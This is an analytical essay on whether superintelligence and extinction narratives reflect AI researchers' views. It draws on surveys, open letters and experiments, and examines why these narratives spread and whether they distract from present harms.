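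In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out who is right. Scholars in other fields don't often change sides after one either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars answered when asked whether such a project had led them or their opponents to shift their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory had "evolved a bit". Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which nobody can do for human extinction, so it would be surprising if people who debated AI risk had found it easier to agree.

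The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts were closer when the question covered a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm from AI over that period was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Part of the original gap therefore seems to be about when a disaster might happen. The longer question also counted more outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, so the extra time may not be the only reason the figures were closer. The difference in timing still matters for deciding what to work on now, because a sceptic who expects trouble centuries from now can leave the problem to other people.

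The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The institute expected one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If the disagreement had rested on short-term predictions, a few such questions might have resolved most of it. On the institute's estimate, the two sides will still disagree widely in 2030, whatever AI can do by then. But the estimate depends on people's predictions of how they would react to future events, which may be no more reliable than the tournament's predictions about AI. A sceptic who said in 2023 that no advance before 2030 would change their mind much said so before a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

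## Does the popularity of superintelligence narratives follow researchers' opinions?

In a superintelligence narrative, the most important fact about AI is that superintelligence is coming, and usually that people may lose control of it. The popularity of these narratives did not follow researchers' opinions in 2023. Warnings of extinction made headlines that spring, but the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in October 2023.

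### How popular are the narratives?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both books made New York Times bestseller lists, but that doesn't show whether more people believed in the danger in 2025 than in 2014, because people also buy books they disagree with and the lists only rank a book against others on sale at the time.

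Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed thirty years of New York Times articles in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that fear of losing control of AI had become more common toward the end of the period. Their data end in 2016, so they don't cover the publicity of 2023.

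O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL write that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first "despite the prominence given to these risks in media and policy". They did not measure media coverage, though they may well be right about it. They could have sorted a sample of news articles into the same categories as their survey answers. If about 3% of the articles had been mainly about extinction, press coverage would have matched the researchers' priorities.

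Repeated polls give a clearer trend. The Pew Research Center regularly asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 50% in June 2025. Nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release and the first open letters, and the figure has hardly changed since. But people may be more concerned than excited because of job losses or fake videos, so the trend doesn't measure belief in superintelligence.

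People may also worry about a danger without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate stories about extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that the public worries more about AI when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

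How often the word "superintelligence" appears is now a poor measure of interest in the idea. On 29 September 2026, a White House executive order told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean any kind of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI. An agency may now use the term for a spam filter, so its use in official documents would surge even if interest in machines smarter than people did not.

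### What did the open letters say?

Three open letters did much to publicise the dangers of advanced AI:

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Ban the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met |
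| Some well-known signatories | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |

The first letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In it, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. Two of the letter's four main questions were about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The others were about losing control of civilisation and about developing "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Someone worried only about propaganda could therefore have had good reason to sign.

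The second letter was a single sentence saying that the world should treat reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", along with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) covered the launch. Hinton and Bengio had signed, but no leader from Meta had, and neither had Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

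The statement calls extinction risk "a global priority", which is a much weaker claim than calling it the most urgent problem. It also names pandemics and nuclear war, and someone who ranked AI third behind them could honestly sign it. The press release went a little further and described the risk as "one of the world's most important problems", but that doesn't put it first either.

Some critics thought even "a global priority" went too far. A day after the launch, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. The signatories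 could have answered either way without contradicting the sentence they had signed.

The third letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is the only one that mentions superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement makes scientific consensus on safety a condition for lifting the ban, but it doesn't claim that scientists agree on how urgent the problem is. A signatory might think that superintelligence is centuries away and that a ban would do no harm in the meantime.

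More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and actors. This range is impressive evidence of political support, but it makes the list a less useful guide to what AI researchers think.

In the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans were against a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". Both claims overstate the evidence. The institute's poll found that 5% of Americans supported the existing unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure. Asked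 directly about superintelligence, 64% said nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The signatures show that some experts want a ban, but not how many.

### Why can't signatures measure agreement?

Calculating a percentage of support requires knowing how many people could have said yes, but an open letter shows only how many did. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories a week after the pause letter was published. Even if all 1,100 were AI researchers, they would amount to 6% of the 18,459 people AI Impacts invited to its survey that autumn, or 0.7% of the 165,226 authors in UCL's pool.

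The 94% or 99% of researchers who didn't sign the letter did not necessarily disagree with it. Most of them may never have considered signing. Others may have agreed with the letter but disliked petitions, or feared trouble with an employer. A letter also doesn't record opposition, so a view that 10% of the field supports and 90% rejects can attract as many signatures as one that everybody supports.

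The number of signatures can be uncertain. The institute's website shows 31,810 for the pause letter, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported that it gained over 50,000 in less than two months. For the superintelligence statement, one of the institute's pages shows 134,015 signatures and another shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a separate petition. The pages may date from different times. Most signatories are presumably members of the public.

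Signing a letter also doesn't mean that the person believes it. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

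Many of the experts interviewed had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. But the interviews show that even experts sometimes sign only to ask for a slowdown.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier had a similar experience after signing the extinction statement. Two days after its launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but no cause for panic. He was surprised that newspapers reported it as a warning of extinction, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

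The Center for AI Safety says its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* is meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take them seriously. A list of names suits that purpose well, because Hinton and Bengio alone disprove the claim that no serious scientist is worried. The organisers of this and the other letters did not set out to measure opinion.

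Surveys have since asked groups of known size whether they agree with the statement's exact wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study, cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. At the Harvard event, 89 people completed the surveys before and after the talk, and 93% of them agreed beforehand.

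The Harvard answers also show that people with different opinions about the risk can agree with the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the talk, 57% of those 89 people put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or higher. So at least 36% agreed that the risk should be a global priority while putting the chance below 40%. A survey that put the same sentence to a random sample of AI researchers, with "disagree" as an option, would reveal more about their agreement than collecting more signatures.

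### Did researchers become more worried as publicity grew?

The table compares researchers' answers to AI Impacts with the American public's answers to Pew. A dash means there is no comparable figure here.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | – | 5% | 5% | – | – |
| Researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance | – | – | 48% | 38% | – | – |
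| Researchers who wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | – | 68% | 70% | – | – |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | – | 37% | About 40% | About 50% | 51% | 50% |

The publicity does not seem to have followed a rise in researchers' estimates. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the median estimate stayed the same and the share giving at least 10% fell. That drop is weak evidence that estimates fell overall, because researchers' answers to the direct questions about extinction barely changed.

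The surge in publicity must therefore have had another cause. ChatGPT is an obvious candidate, because it let millions of people try a capable AI system, which probably made warnings about machines smarter than people seem less like science fiction. This could have happened without researchers raising their estimates of the danger.

Researchers' opinions on priorities did change before the publicity of 2023. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, then by only two more in the following year. The public's concern rose mostly in that last year. This order is consistent with the public having followed researchers, but also with researchers having followed an earlier narrative. Bostrom's book came out two years before the first AI Impacts survey, and some respondents in 2022 may have read it or heard its arguments from colleagues.

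Karanam suggests that influence has run in this second direction. She notes that more UCL respondents worried about control or alignment than about existential risk, and thinks this shows that the language of existential risk has spread from a niche to the mainstream. This is plausible, but UCL asked its question only once, so its results can't show a change over time. Respondents may also have learned about the control problem from a program that didn't do what they intended.

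Hearing a superintelligence narrative changed some people's minds at the Harvard event. Soares presented the argument of his book for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

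Soares co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend, and ten experts are far too few to generalise from. Still, if newcomers are easier to persuade than people who know the subject, a popular book could make the public more worried while hardly affecting researchers. It is unknown whether the 2025 book had this effect, since it came out after Pew's June 2025 poll and almost two years after the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

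### Is the public more worried than the experts?

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States gave Pew in 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. The experts' answers represent only those who responded, because nobody has reliable figures on the whole profession against which to adjust them.

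The table adds figures from *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
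| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Members of the public were more than three times as likely as experts to be mainly concerned about AI. The larger number of men in the expert sample doesn't explain the gap. Men outnumbered women by roughly three to one, and 63% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect, still far above the public's 17%. Similarly, 28% of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers in UCL's international survey.

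But the public and experts gave almost the same answers on inaccurate information and bias. Among the specific concerns, the largest gap was about jobs. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts also worried more that the United States would regulate AI too little than too much.

None of the specific concerns that McClain and colleagues report is about extinction or superintelligence, so their survey can't show how much these narratives contributed to the public's worry. The large gaps on jobs and human connection suggest that much of the worry has other sources. The survey also doesn't establish that superintelligence narratives persuaded the 51%, or that only the experts' 15% take extinction seriously. In the AI Impacts survey, nearly half of the people who expected AI to do more good than harm still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

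### Why did the narratives spread?

O'Donovan and colleagues blame a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices", mainly technology leaders and prominent scientists. They say the media amplify these voices and simplify the arguments. The letters partly support this account. Bengio signed all three, and Struckman and Kupiec observed that the public learned the opinions of only a few signatories of the pause letter, such as Musk and Tegmark.

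But fame alone can't explain why the alarming account spread. LeCun is about as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, and he has publicly dismissed the danger for years. Perhaps a warning of extinction makes better news than a reassurance. Schneier's experience fits this explanation. He had paid more attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but newspapers put "extinction" in their headlines.

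O'Donovan and colleagues add an idea from the sociology of technology, that people who work directly on a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, because they see its faults and surprises every day. Confident predictions of doom or paradise would then come mostly from outside the laboratory. This may be true of many commentators, but Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind modern AI, so distance from the technology is a poor explanation for their warnings. The UCL survey also didn't measure how certain its respondents were.

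Lazar, Howard and Narayanan suspected a commercial motive behind the extinction statement. They argued that the company leaders who signed it had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position, and they warned against people who hope to make money by handing out fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters". Company leaders could benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But this motive can't explain why university professors signed, and it fits the superintelligence statement badly, because that statement asked for a ban on something that many leading AI companies say they intend to build. Its launch announcement names no head of such a company among the signatories.

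Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) emphasise organisation and money in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The AI safety community they describe draws on effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Its members have found jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations, where they can keep its ideas in public debate. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has more than 35 full-time staff, according to Hardin, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

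This convincingly explains how the narratives reached so many people, but it is less useful for judging whether they are right, since successful causes of every kind have staff and donors. AI companies can also spend far more on promoting hopeful accounts of AI than charities can spend on warnings, so money alone should have favoured the optimists.

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski sought to explain the popularity of superintelligence by the appeal of the idea itself. He said that programmers enjoy thinking about it and can't test it by experiment, and compared it to string theory. He also imagined people in strange robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO would soon visit Earth. One could examine their evidence, or notice that they seemed to belong to a cult and close the door. Cegłowski thought the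 second response was reasonable, including toward believers in superintelligence.

Cegłowski suggests that clever people are especially vulnerable to the idea of superintelligence. AI researchers should then be among the first to succumb, yet their median estimate of the risk is 5% and few of them name extinction as their greatest worry. Harvard undergraduates were also much less likely than ordinary voters to agree with the extinction statement, but those two polls were a year apart and used different methods, so they are only weak evidence against him. The larger problem with his argument is that people can enjoy a true idea as much as a false one. His comparison gives a busy person a reason not to investigate, but someone has to examine the arguments to find out whether they are sound.

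Grace and colleagues offer the simplest explanation, that the public warnings reflect a real concern among researchers. They note that prominent scientists had spoken about existential risk, and conclude from their surveys that the concern is "not limited to a small number of experts, but widely held". The best evidence is the 2022 survey, conducted months before ChatGPT and the letters. Most respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5% chance, and they can't have picked up the idea from the publicity of 2023.

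This explanation can also account for the flat median. Imagine 100 researchers who each put the chance of disaster at 5% but say nothing because they assume their colleagues would laugh. A famous scientist then signs a letter, and 30 of them start talking to journalists. Coverage of the danger rises from nothing to a great deal, but the median estimate is still 5%. The Center for AI Safety described a similar reluctance when it wrote that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns.

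But the concern that became visible differed somewhat from researchers' own. The typical respondent thought disaster unlikely and a good outcome more probable, and more than half thought that people's worries about AI came largely from misunderstanding the research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a much stronger claim. The surveys can explain why journalists could easily find worried experts, but the prominence of the most alarming version also depended on famous advocates, well-organised campaigns and newspapers' preference for dramatic warnings.

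### Do the narratives distract people from present harms?

Critics such as Tim van Erven fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. If they are right, the popularity of superintelligence narratives would matter even to people who don't believe them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

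They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then reported how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

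The experiment assigned headlines at random, so it is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison between people who read different newspapers. It is strong evidence against the claim that a frightening headline makes readers forget about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of hearing the same story for years.

The method also made it hard to detect a change in which risk worried people most, because participants could report high concern about every risk, just as AI Impacts' respondents could call all eleven of its scenarios extreme. Someone whose greatest worry changed from biased hiring software to extinction might have given biased software the same rating as before. An experimenter could test for this by asking people to name their greatest worry after reading the headlines.

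Many critics are also more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. A person can worry about two things at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and research funders have limited money, so attention to extinction can leave less for present harms such as fraud. Publicity about extinction might still help with present harms if it persuaded a government to set up an AI regulator that dealt with both. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had no committee time or grant money to allocate, so their study couldn't measure this kind of distraction. Measuring it would require comparing what legislators debated and what funders paid for before and after the letters of 2023.
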